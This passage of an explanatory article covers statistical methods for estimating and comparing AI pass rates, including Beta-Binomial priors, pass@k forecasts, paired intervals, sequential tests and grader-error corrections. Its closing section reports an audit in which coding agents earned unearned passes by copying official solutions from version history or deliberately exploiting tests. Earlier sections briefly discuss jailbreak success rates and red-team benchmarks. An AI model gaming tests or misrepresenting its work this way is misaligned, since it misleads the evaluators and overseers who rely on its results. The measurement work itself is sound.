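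Tironi and colleagues found errors of about this size on real data. Their 104 groups each consist of one language model, or one reasoning setting of it, on one benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts at every task. Eighty groups cover 20 open models on the four mathematics competitions used in *Don't Pass@k*. Another 20 groups cover newer competitions, and four cover a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions from 72 fields. The team gave each method only some of the attempts and compared its estimates with direct estimates from all 80. The table shows the average errors in percentage points, with "plug-in" for the obvious method:

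| Benchmarks | Quantity | Plug-in, 5 attempts | Fitted prior, 5 attempts | Plug-in, 10 attempts | Fitted prior, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four competitions, 30 tasks each | pass^60 | 17.0 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| | pass@60 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Newer competitions, 30 to 53 tasks each | pass^60 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 6.9 |
| | pass@60 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Graduate-level questions, 3,600 tasks | pass^60 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
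| | pass@60 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 1.2 |

With five attempts, the fitted prior cuts the error by a factor of 2 to 11. The gain is largest on the 3,600 questions. More tasks make the fitted prior more precise, but they don't improve the plug-in method, which makes the same mistake on every task.

The fitted prior also reduces the number of attempts needed. To get the average error at k = 60 down to three points, the median group needed 15 attempts per task with the fitted prior and 35 with the plug-in method. An evaluator can't use this error threshold to decide when to stop testing, because measuring the error requires the results of all 80 attempts.

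A direct estimate is better once there are at least k attempts per task. If a task has 7 passes in 10 attempts, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts are both passes, so the direct estimate of pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47. In general, if y of m attempts passed, the direct estimate for k passes in a row is C(y, k)/C(m, k). It is unbiased and assumes nothing about the other tasks, but it doesn't exist when m is less than k. With 60 attempts per task on the four competitions, the average error for pass^60 was 1.5 points for the direct estimate and 2.0 for the fitted prior. That comparison slightly favours the direct estimate, because the reference value uses the same formula and includes the same 60 attempts.

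### How wide are the intervals?

Tironi and colleagues also used the fitted curve to compute 95% intervals for 20 language models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five attempts per problem. The intervals averaged 30 points wide for pass^60 and 25 points for pass@60. For one model on the 3,600 questions, again with five attempts each, the average width across various values of k was only 2.7 points. This is the reduction one would expect if the width depends mainly on the number of tasks, since there are 120 times as many tasks and √120 is about 11.

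All of the AIME intervals contained the value from 80 attempts, but this is a weaker check than it seems. The intervals allow for another 30 problems being easier or harder, while the reference value comes from the same 30 problems. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues showed that such intervals are almost certain to contain the average over the tested tasks. A proper check would require new problems. The 20 models also attempted the same problems, so their results are far from independent.

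A 30-point interval is useful when the alternative is a plug-in estimate that is off by 17 points and has no interval, but it is too wide to show which of two similar models is more reliable.

### Forecasting rare successes

Forecasts of pass@k matter for safety testing as well as for measuring ability. If a "pass" means that a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards, pass@1,000 is the share of harmful requests that get through at least once in 1,000 tries. A company with millions of users has to worry about this number even when a single try almost never works.

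In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested how well a fitted Beta distribution predicts pass@k. They used existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from three sources: programming contests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from roughly one to 100 attempts per problem, then compared the predictions with the results from all 10,000 attempts.

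The most common alternative is to plot the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k for the values of k that the data cover, and extend a straight line through the points. In the tests, this often predicted pass rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. For a single problem with some passes and some failures, the estimate of pass@1 determines the estimates for all other k. The points also differ in precision, and the true curve may become straight only at values of k beyond the data, or never.

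An earlier method also used a Beta distribution but fitted it to binned observed pass rates, and it consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. Fitting the Beta-Binomial likelihood directly to the counts gave the estimates closest to the true values across the models and datasets. Unlike the observed rates, the counts show how much evidence there is about each problem.

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how attempts were divided among problems. At large k, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hardest problems. Even a problem with a pass rate of 25% has only about a 3% chance of remaining unsolved after 12 attempts, so it matters little whether its rate is 25% or 75%. Their program always gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest passes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. This rule would distort a pooled pass rate but not the Beta-Binomial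 likelihood, because each choice depends only on earlier results. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few problems were much harder than the rest. On the real datasets, the team found it difficult to separate the rule's benefit from that of their improved fitting method.

These forecasts are for repeated fresh attempts, and a single longer attempt may behave differently. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* compares the two on 57 olympiad problems. It uses 24 short attempts per problem to predict whether one attempt with eight times the computing budget will succeed, assuming the long attempt is equivalent to eight short ones. Fitting a shared Beta prior barely changed the forecasts. Over 171 long attempts, the typical error in the number solved was 5.92 with the prior and 5.94 without it.

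That is unsurprising, because a direct estimate works well with 24 attempts per problem and a forecast that covers only eight. For Claude Opus 4.8, both forecasts were off by about seven. A method that separately measured how well the model completes a proof from a given outline reduced the error to about three. The forecasts failed because they treated a long attempt as several short ones, and no choice of prior on the short attempts could have fixed that.

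### When one Beta curve is too simple

A Beta curve can have a single hump, rise or fall across the whole range, or form a U with peaks at both ends. It can't have both a hump in the middle and a separate peak at zero. Pass rates on a real benchmark could easily have that shape, for example if the system never passes some tasks and passes each of the others about half the time.

Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible for a system and each of the other 70% has a pass rate of 0.5. The average pass rate is 0.35, and pass@k can never exceed 0.70, however many attempts the system makes. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance, approximately Beta(1.17, 2.17), predicts a pass@60 of 0.98.

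With two attempts per task, we could not detect this mistake however many tasks we tested, because the true distribution and that Beta curve both predict no passes on 47.5% of tasks, one pass on 35% and two on 17.5%. With five attempts per task, the true distribution predicts no passes on about 32% of tasks, while the Beta curve predicts about 25%.

This is because pass^k is the average of θ^k over the tasks. With m attempts per task, we can estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^m directly from the results, but not the average of any higher power. Tironi and colleagues use this to work out how complicated a curve the data can support. When they predict results for 60 attempts from five, the averages of all powers above the fifth come from the assumed shape of the curve. The good results in their tests show that a Beta shape is often close enough, but they don't show that five attempts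 are enough to check it.

A mixture of Beta distributions is more flexible. It divides the tasks into groups with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, each with its own a and b. Both formulas carry over as weighted averages, for example

pass^k = Σ w_h × B(a_h + k, b_h) / B(a_h, b_h)

where h numbers the groups. Each additional Beta curve adds three parameters: its a, its b and its weight. Five attempts per task can therefore identify at most two curves, which have five parameters in total.

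Tironi and colleagues chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so a second curve is much easier to justify on a large benchmark. It must improve the log-likelihood by an average of about 0.17 per task with 30 tasks, but only 0.0034 per task with 3,600.

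BIC selected a single curve in 98% of fits on the four competitions and 93% on the newer ones, but in only 43% on the 3,600 questions. With five attempts per question, it always selected one curve. With 35 or more, it selected two or three in 75% of fits. For a few dozen tasks, one Beta curve is a reasonable choice mainly because there is too little data to support a better model.

For pass@k, the most important departure from a Beta curve is a group of tasks with a pass rate of exactly zero. Under any Beta distribution with positive parameters, the probability of such a task is zero, so pass@k always approaches 1 as k grows. A zero-inflated model adds a parameter z for the share of impossible tasks:

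pass@k = (1 − z) × [ 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) ]

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues), another 2026 workshop paper, tested several priors on three coding benchmarks. Modelling pass rates of zero explicitly was particularly informative where many tasks had pass rates near zero. Wang reached a similar conclusion from the fitted curves. Since every language model failed some questions, Wang suggests giving those questions a pass rate of exactly zero instead of drawing it from the Beta distribution.

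z is hard to estimate from a small test because an impossible task and a very difficult one both produce a row of failures. An evaluator who wants to predict far beyond the available attempts should fit the model with and without z and report both answers. If the two answers differ widely, as 0.70 and 0.98 do, making more attempts at the tasks with no passes will help more than a better formula. Reading those tasks will too, since some may be impossible only because of a mistake in the answer key.

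Kazdan and colleagues make the same point about their own method. Even with unlimited attempts at every problem, the fitted Beta distribution might not give the true pass@k, because the actual pass rates may not follow a Beta distribution. With that many attempts, though, the evaluator could estimate pass@k directly.

### Prompts in place of tasks

The groups in a Beta-Binomial model can be prompt wordings instead of tasks, which helps an evaluator estimate how much wording can change a language model's score. Tironi and colleagues give each wording its own pass rate over the questions in a benchmark. The fitted Beta curve, or mixture, describes how these rates vary.

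The Beta method was tested on 855 sets of results from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with each set covering 100 prompt wordings. It estimated the whole distribution of scores from only 300 answers per set, or about three per wording. The estimated distribution differed from the actual one by an average of 3.7 percentage points. A competing method that estimates an effect for every wording and every question was off by 8.5 points. A third method, which also uses information about the text of the prompts and questions, was less accurate than the Beta method with 300 answers (5.9 points) but more accurate with 1,500 (1.1 points, compared with 1.5).

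The Beta method does this well even though it wrongly assumes that all the answers to one wording are independent attempts with the same pass rate. Some questions are much harder than others, so a wording that happens to get three easy questions will look better than it is. Pooling across 100 wordings reduces the effect of this error on the estimated distribution, but three answers are still far too few to identify the best wording.

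## How sure can one be that one system passes more often than another?

Suppose system A passes 17 of 20 tests and system B passes 13 of 20, each on its own set of tasks. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(18, 4) for A and Beta(14, 8) for B. To find the probability that A has the higher pass rate, a program draws one pass rate from each posterior, notes which is higher, and repeats this many times:

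```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng()
a = rng.beta(18, 4, size=100_000)
b = rng.beta(14, 8, size=100_000)

(a > b).mean()                     # about 0.92
np.percentile(a - b, [2.5, 97.5])  # about -0.07 to 0.43
(a - b > 0.10).mean()              # about 0.74
```

A is ahead in 92% of the draws, and this share is the probability of superiority. For the difference between the pass rates, the same draws give a 95% credible interval of −7 to +43 percentage points, which includes zero.

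These two results are consistent and come from the same posterior. An equal-tailed 95% interval excludes zero only if the probability of superiority is above 97.5% or below 2.5%, so at 92% the interval includes zero.

The relevant probability depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between A and B at the same price should choose A, even if the probability that A is better were only 60%. Averaged over the posterior, A's pass rate is about half a percentage point below that of the better system, and B's is about 19 points below. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that A is better needs stronger evidence, because a 92% probability leaves a one in twelve chance that the claim is false. If switching to A is only worthwhile for a gain of at least ten points, the relevant probability is the 74% chance of a gain that large.

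Fisher's exact test, the classical alternative, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.14 for these results, while the Bayesian analysis gives an 8% probability that B is better. Bowyer and colleagues explain the gap by citing a 1969 result that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian calculation with very cautious priors, which here add one failure to A's results and one pass to B's. In their simulations with small samples, intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide, and normal-approximation intervals for the difference were too narrow. The Bayesian intervals had good coverage at every sample size, but the simulation again drew the true pass rates from the prior the analysis assumed.

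### Do the intervals have to be separate?

Many people compare two systems by checking whether their error bars overlap, which is a much stricter test than it looks. *Don't Pass@k* also treats non-overlapping credible intervals as the sign of a meaningful gap.

If each system's estimated pass rate has a standard error of s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s either side of its centre, so the two intervals separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 times s, or about 1.41s. Requiring that the intervals not overlap therefore means requiring a gap of 3.92/√2 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference, instead of the 1.96 needed for the usual 95% standard.

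For two equally good systems, the overlap rule wrongly declares a difference about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, but it also misses more real differences. If a true difference is large enough for the 1.96 standard to detect it 80% of the time, the overlap rule detects it only 51% of the time. With 100 tests per system and pass rates near 80%, the overlap rule requires an observed gap of about 16 percentage points instead of 11.

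The same thing happens with 20 tests. If A passes 17 and B passes 11, the probability of superiority is 97.8%, and the interval for the difference just excludes zero. Yet the separate intervals, 0.637 to 0.946 for A and 0.340 to 0.743 for B, overlap by about ten percentage points. They would not overlap if B passed 8 tests or fewer.

A reader can be confident that two systems differ when their intervals don't overlap, but an overlap alone isn't enough to tell whether the systems differ. An evaluator who wants readers to compare systems by eye could plot intervals of about 83% instead. When the standard errors are equal, these stop overlapping at roughly the point where a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Reporting the difference with its own interval is better still.

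### When both systems attempt the same tasks

Most evaluations run both systems on the same tasks. A hard task then tends to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both, and this shared luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If C is the covariance between the two systems' results on a task, the variance of the difference in observed pass rates over n tasks is

[ θ_A(1 − θ_A) + θ_B(1 − θ_B) − 2C ] / n

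When the two systems have similar pass rates and their results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of tasks would. It also makes the overlap rule worse, since the rule then requires the difference to be 3.92 times its standard error. If the systems tend to succeed on different tasks, C is negative and the variance goes up.

For a paired comparison, the evaluator needs to know how often the systems disagreed. Let x be the number of tasks that only A passed, and y the number that only B passed. The observed difference in pass rates is (x − y)/n, and tasks that both systems passed or both failed contribute nothing to it.

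The Bonett-Price interval is a simple formula for this case. As PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* explains, it adds 1 to x, 1 to y and 2 to n before applying the normal approximation:

p = (x + 1)/(n + 2) and q = (y + 1)/(n + 2)

p − q ± 1.96 × √( (p + q − (p − q)²) / (n + 2) )

One can also use a conjugate Bayesian model in which each task has four possible outcomes: both systems pass, only A passes, only B passes, or neither passes. If the four probabilities have a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with each outcome's count added to its parameter. A is better when "only A" is more probable than "only B", so the posterior probability that A is better equals the probability that a Beta(1 + x, 1 + y) variable exceeds one half, where x is the number of tasks only A passed and y is the number only B passed.

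If A passes 17 and B passes 13 of the same 20 tasks, there are only four ways for the results to line up:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Both pass | Neither passes | Bonett-Price 95% interval | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 13 | 3 | −0.02 to 0.39 | 97% |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | −0.06 to 0.42 | 94% |
| 6 | 2 | 11 | 1 | −0.09 to 0.45 | 91% |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | −0.12 to 0.48 | 89% |

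The third row is close to what independent results would produce. In the first row, A passed every task that B passed and four more, so the evidence for A is stronger even though each system's score is the same in both rows. A leaderboard that publishes only the two scores doesn't show which row applies, so evaluators should publish results for each task to let readers do the paired analysis.

### The dispute over the paired Bayesian model

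Bowyer and colleagues use a different paired model, with a uniform prior on each system's pass rate. For each task, the model draws a pair of hidden scores, one per system, from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and a system passes if its score is above zero. The means of the scores are set to match the systems' pass rates. The correlation ρ between the scores describes how far the systems succeed on the same tasks. The prior on ρ is a Beta(4, 2) distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1, with a mean of 1/3 and about an 81% probability that ρ is positive.

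In their simulations with up to 100 tasks, this model had close to the stated coverage, while every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below the stated level in small samples. As before, the simulated data came from the model's own priors. They also ran simulations with fixed pass rates. When the two rates were equal, the Bayesian interval and the paired normal approximation had similar coverage, but the Bayesian interval had much better coverage as the rates moved apart. They recommend the paired model, but consider two separate Beta posteriors a reasonable and easier substitute.

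Bonett-Price was not among their competitors. Arawjo included both in a 2026 comparison on simulated pass/fail data with 15 to 100 tasks, and chose Bonett-Price for the evalstats package:

| | Bonett-Price | Paired Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of 95% intervals | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Lowest coverage in any setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives when the systems are equal | 1.2% | 2.3% |
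| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Average width | 0.261 | 0.267 |

This advantage is narrow. On average, both methods are more cautious than they need to be, and the Bayesian one detects more of the real differences. The lowest coverage figures are also noisy, because each setting had only 300 simulated datasets. Across several hundred settings, even a method with exactly 95% coverage would probably have a minimum of about 91%. A minimum of 91.7% is therefore consistent with correct coverage, while 89.0% suggests a modest shortfall. On samples from real benchmarks, the two methods had nearly the same interval score, 0.351 for Bonett-Price and 0.352 for the Bayesian model.

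More seriously, the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 tasks. Arawjo also lists a Bayesian test for pass/fail data, apparently built on the same model. Its false-positive rate rises from 2.1% with 20 tasks to 6.4% with 75 and 9.4% with 100, whereas a sound method's rate should settle at 5% as the number of tasks grows.

Arawjo's appendix on paired intervals justifies the choice of Bonett-Price by its worst-case coverage, false positives and speed, but does not explain the deterioration. The most likely cause is the computation, because the model itself should fit better with more tasks. Its three unknowns can reproduce practically any set of probabilities for the four outcomes. Its prior does give little weight to correlations very close to 1, but underestimating the correlation makes the interval too wide, which would reduce false positives.

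The computation, however, uses the same importance sampling from the prior that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped results, and fewer of the draws are useful as the data accumulate. Suppose two systems each pass about 80 of 100 tasks and disagree on only four. These results suggest a correlation above 0.9, but only about 2% of draws from the prior have a correlation that high, and few of those will also have both pass rates nearly right. An interval based on so few useful draws is erratic and often too narrow, which produces false positives.

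This explanation is an inference, but it is easy to test by rerunning Arawjo's simulations with many more draws or with a grid. A program can also detect the problem as it occurs. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2015) fit a curve to the largest weights, which steadies the estimate and shows when it is unreliable.

In the meantime, an evaluator can avoid the problem. Bonett-Price gives a reliable interval for the difference in pass rates, and the Dirichlet model gives the probability of superiority from an exact formula that works for any number of tasks.

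### Stopping when the answer looks clear

To save money, an evaluator may want to check the posterior after every few tasks and stop once it looks decisive. Bayesian theory seems to permit this, because a stopping rule that depends only on the results so far multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve the pass rates, and this factor cancels when the posterior is normalized. After 17 passes in 20 tests, the posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned 20 tests or stopped there because the result looked good.

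If the prior is right, the stated probabilities also remain correct however often the evaluator looks at the results. For example, an evaluator might compare many pairs of systems with pass rates drawn from the prior, stopping each comparison when the probability of superiority reaches 97.5%. About 97.5% of the resulting claims would be true.

But this is an average over the prior, and it does not protect against false alarms when two systems are equally good. Each extra look is another chance for luck to push the posterior past the threshold. In large samples, with equally spaced looks and a threshold of 97.5% in either direction, the false-positive rate is:

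| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

Both statements are true because independent uniform priors give only a 4% probability that two pass rates are within two percentage points of each other. That may be acceptable for two unrelated systems, but successive versions of one system are often that close. For such versions, the prior makes near-ties too improbable, and near-ties are where repeated looks at the data do the most harm.

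### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that has to handle this problem. A developer sets a required pass rate, runs the agent a fixed number of times, and computes a 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate. The agent passes the check if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

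Bhardwaj's example has a requirement of 85% and an agent that keeps passing 90% of its attempts. The intervals here are recomputed, because the published ones are slightly off:

| Attempts | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

Allowing a third verdict is better than forcing every result into pass or fail, but that verdict will be very common. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% needs at least 48 passes in 50 attempts to pass this check, which happens only 11% of the time. Even with 200 attempts, it passes the check only 56% of the time.

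The rule's error guarantee assumes that the number of attempts was fixed in advance. A developer who sees "inconclusive" will naturally run more attempts and check again, which breaks that assumption. An agent exactly at the required rate has roughly a 2.5% chance of being rated a pass on a single check, and about a 10% chance of being rated a pass at least once over ten equally spaced checks.

Bhardwaj offers Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, for testing in stages. It compares two specific pass rates, such as 90% (acceptable) and 80% (too low), using a running score. Each successful attempt adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, and each failed attempt adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. With a 5% limit on wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% limit on wrongly passing a bad one, testing stops when the score reaches −2.25, and the agent passes, or 2.89, and it fails. Twenty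 straight successes are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes. These thresholds already allow for checking the score after every attempt.

Bhardwaj puts the expected number of attempts at 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for both. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 100, so the sequential test needs roughly half as many. The sequential test usually takes longer for an agent whose true rate lies between 80% and 90%.

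AgentAssay also has a Bayesian rule for comparing a new version with an old one. It uses two Beta posteriors to calculate the probability that the pass rate has fallen by more than a chosen margin. With the same 5% and 10% limits, the new version fails if this probability is above 95% and passes if it is below 10%. If the old version passed 17 of 20 tests, the new one passed 13, and the margin is ten points, the probability is 74% and the verdict is inconclusive. If both versions passed 17, the probability would still be nearly 20%, so twenty tests would be too few to pass the new version even though the scores are the same.

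This Bayesian rule does not adjust for repeated looks at the data. A developer who wants to check results in stages can set the number of looks beforehand and raise the threshold. For a two-way comparison with ten equally spaced looks, raising the threshold for the probability of superiority from 97.5% to about 99.5% brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. For small samples or unequal batches, it is safer to simulate the whole plan with two equally good systems and count how often one is declared better.

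Comparing many systems at once has a similar effect, since every pair is another chance for a false alarm. For small evaluations, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval to 0.95^(1/m) for m pairs. Five systems make ten pairs, so the level rises to 99.5% and a normal-based interval becomes about 43% wider. In Arawjo's simulations with 3 to 20 systems, these wider intervals contained all of the true differences at once at least 95% of the time on average.

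## Which broken assumptions make the estimate wrong?

The intervals in the earlier sections cover only the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. They assume that the tests are independent, apart from any groups the evaluator knows about. They also assume that the grader is always right, that a pass shows real ability, and that the tests resemble the work the system will do. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate can be far from the truth even when the interval is narrow.

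### Near-copies among the prompts

The hierarchical model handles known groups, such as several attempts at one task. Test sets can also contain unlabelled groups, because authors often write many prompts from one template or reword a prompt they like.

Suppose a test has 40 prompts, and 20 of them are rewordings of a single question. The system passes all 20 rewordings and 10 of the other 20 prompts. With a uniform prior, 30 passes in 40 give an interval of 0.60 to 0.86. If the rewordings count as one question, the system has passed 11 of 21, and the interval is 0.32 to 0.72. If the system had failed all 20 rewordings instead, its observed pass rate would have been 25%, compared with 48% (10 of 21) when they count as one question. Rewordings can push the estimate either way, but they make the interval too narrow. Adding more of them makes this worse, so the evaluator needs new questions.

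An unbroken run of passes is also weaker evidence when prompts are related. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that AdvBench, a safety benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, which takes 299 straight passes in the classical test. That conclusion assumes the prompts are approximately independent. If they instead came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, a system with a 1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts 9% of the time under the Beta-Binomial model, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent.

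In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) look for hidden groups of prompts automatically. Software converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. A clustering program then uses the embeddings to sort the prompts into S groups. In the model, all prompts in group g have the same pass rate p_g, and each p_g has a Beta(1, 1) prior. The right number of groups is unknown, so S also has a prior, centred on about half the number of prompts.

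For a given S, the usual Beta update applies to each group. If group g has k_g passes and f_g failures over all its prompts and runs, the probability of the results is proportional to

Π B(1 + k_g, 1 + f_g)

with one factor for each group. The program uses this product as the weight for each value of S in importance sampling, then averages the group pass rates, giving every group equal weight.

The team tested the statistical model on four sets of 36 to 64 adversarial prompts, running two small language models 25 times on every prompt. In cross-validation, grouping the prompts reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. Methods that treat every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

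The grouping can change a comparison between models. On one set of 58 prompts, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time against one model and 21% against the other. The estimates were 26% and 24% with automatic grouping, and 20% and 23% with manual grouping, which reverses the order. The estimates change partly because grouping replaces the average over prompts with the average over groups. Weighting each group equally makes sense if the number of copies is an accident of how someone wrote the test, but less sense if a group is large because users often send that kind of prompt.

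The corrected intervals are harder to trust. For the model with the 31% rate, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40% and the corrected one was 24% to 28%, even though the correction found fewer independent prompts. The corrected interval is probably narrower because it covers only the groups in the test and treats every run within a group as an independent attempt with the same pass rate. It is probably much too narrow for new kinds of prompts. A shared prior on the group pass rates, as in the hierarchical model, would help.

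Similar wording is also only a clue to dependence, since two software tasks can look unrelated but fail for the same reason. If tasks come from known sources, an evaluator can resample whole sources instead of single tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this with the 12 code repositories behind SWE-bench Verified. Because there are so few repositories, it treats the results as a stress test and doesn't claim that the intervals have the right coverage.

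### A grader that makes mistakes

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If 20% of a system's answers are good, the grader passes

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27

of them. In general, if the grader passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones, the measured rate is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

For this grader, the results are:

| True pass rate | Measured pass rate |
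|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.270 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.67 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.865 |
| 1.00 | 0.950 |

The measured rate is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. The errors cancel at θ = f/(f + 1 − s), which is two thirds here. The measured gap between any two systems is the true gap multiplied by s − f, or 0.85, so a true difference of ten points is measured as 8.5.

When a broken assumption biases the estimate, more tests only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 27 passes in 100 tests, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.36 and contains the true rate of 0.20. With 270 passes in 1,000 tests, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.30 and excludes the true rate.

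An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. People label a sample of answers, which provides estimates of s and f. If the sample contains h₁ good answers and h₀ bad ones, the approximate variance of the corrected estimate is

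[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/h₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/h₀ ] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 tests and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected interval for the example extends about 6.5 percentage points either side of 0.20. Unlimited tests would reduce that only to 5.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Uncertainty about f contributes the most, since most of this system's answers are bad, so extra labels should go mainly to bad answers.

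Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo's package uses, corrects the average directly. In its simplest form, the estimate is the grader's average on all the tests, plus the human average minus the grader's average, both taken on the labelled sample. Suppose the grader passes 27% of 1,000 answers, and in a random sample of 100 of those answers, people pass 21 and the grader passes 28. The estimate is then 0.27 + 0.21 − 0.28 = 0.20. The package requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns that close agreement between the grader and people is not a good reason to skip the correction. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect".

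An evaluator can save labels by using the same s and f in the Rogan–Gladen correction for several systems, but this assumes that the grader has the same error rates on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large violation of this assumption on biology questions. For one grader, s − f was about 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same s and f for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An evaluator who compares systems should therefore label some answers from each one.

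*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests a latent class model that uses repeated verdicts from the same grader in place of human labels. The model treats the true quality of each answer as unknown and estimates it along with the grader's error rates. An answer is good with probability θ. The number of passing verdicts follows a Beta-Binomial distribution with mean rate s if the answer is good and f if it is bad, and both distributions have the same concentration κ. The model resembles the Beta mixtures for task pass rates, but its two groups are good and bad answers. A simpler version uses binomial distributions, which treat the verdicts on an answer as independent.

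The study collected ten verdicts per answer from seven language models, under three prompts and on two sets of answers, giving 42 settings. It compared the fitted error rates with those calculated from human labels. The binomial version underestimated the grader's total error rate, (1 − s) + f, in all 42 settings, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Its 95% interval for f never contained the value from the human labels.

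The binomial version fails because a grader that misjudges an answer tends to make the same mistake when it grades that answer again. On one of the two sets, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Most answers got nearly ten passes or nearly none, and anyone who assumes the verdicts are independent will mistake this consistency for accuracy.

The Beta-Binomial version did better but still underestimated the total error in 26 settings. Its 95% intervals for f contained the human value in 19 of 21 settings on one set of answers and 12 of 21 on the other. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 between verdicts, it underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.19, however many verdicts there were. The model also can't work without labels if the grader passes bad answers at least as often as good ones, which happened in seven settings.

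Human labels for 10% of the answers helped much more than extra verdicts would have. In the other 35 settings, they cut the average error in the estimated share of good answers from 12 percentage points to 3. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the labelled sample had nearly the same share of good answers as the full set, which a random sample would not guarantee.

### Passes the system did not earn

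A grader can apply its rule correctly and still record a pass that is not evidence of ability. For example, a coding agent may find the official solution in a project's version history and copy it. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call this an unearned pass in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The term also covers wrong or incomplete work that a weak check accepts.

Their September 2026 study audited 3,810 passing attempts from 29 model-benchmark combinations. Language-model judges read the record of each attempt and treated the pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it. The team classed an unearned pass as a violation only if there was also evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the test or misrepresented its work.

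Among the passed tasks compared in SWE-Bench Pro V1.0, a set of software-engineering problems, the violation rate was 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. On MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, no model had an unearned rate above 5.4%, even counting unearned passes that were not violations.

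Unearned passes always raise the estimate, and they can change which system looks better. The next table counts all unearned passes on SWE-Bench Pro for the models that made one attempt per task:

| Model | Passes | Unearned | Observed pass rate | Rate counting only earned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 52 of 70 | 39 | 74% | 19% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 | 4 | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 | 31 | 100% | 70% |
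| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 | 73 | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 | 4 | 92% | 88% |

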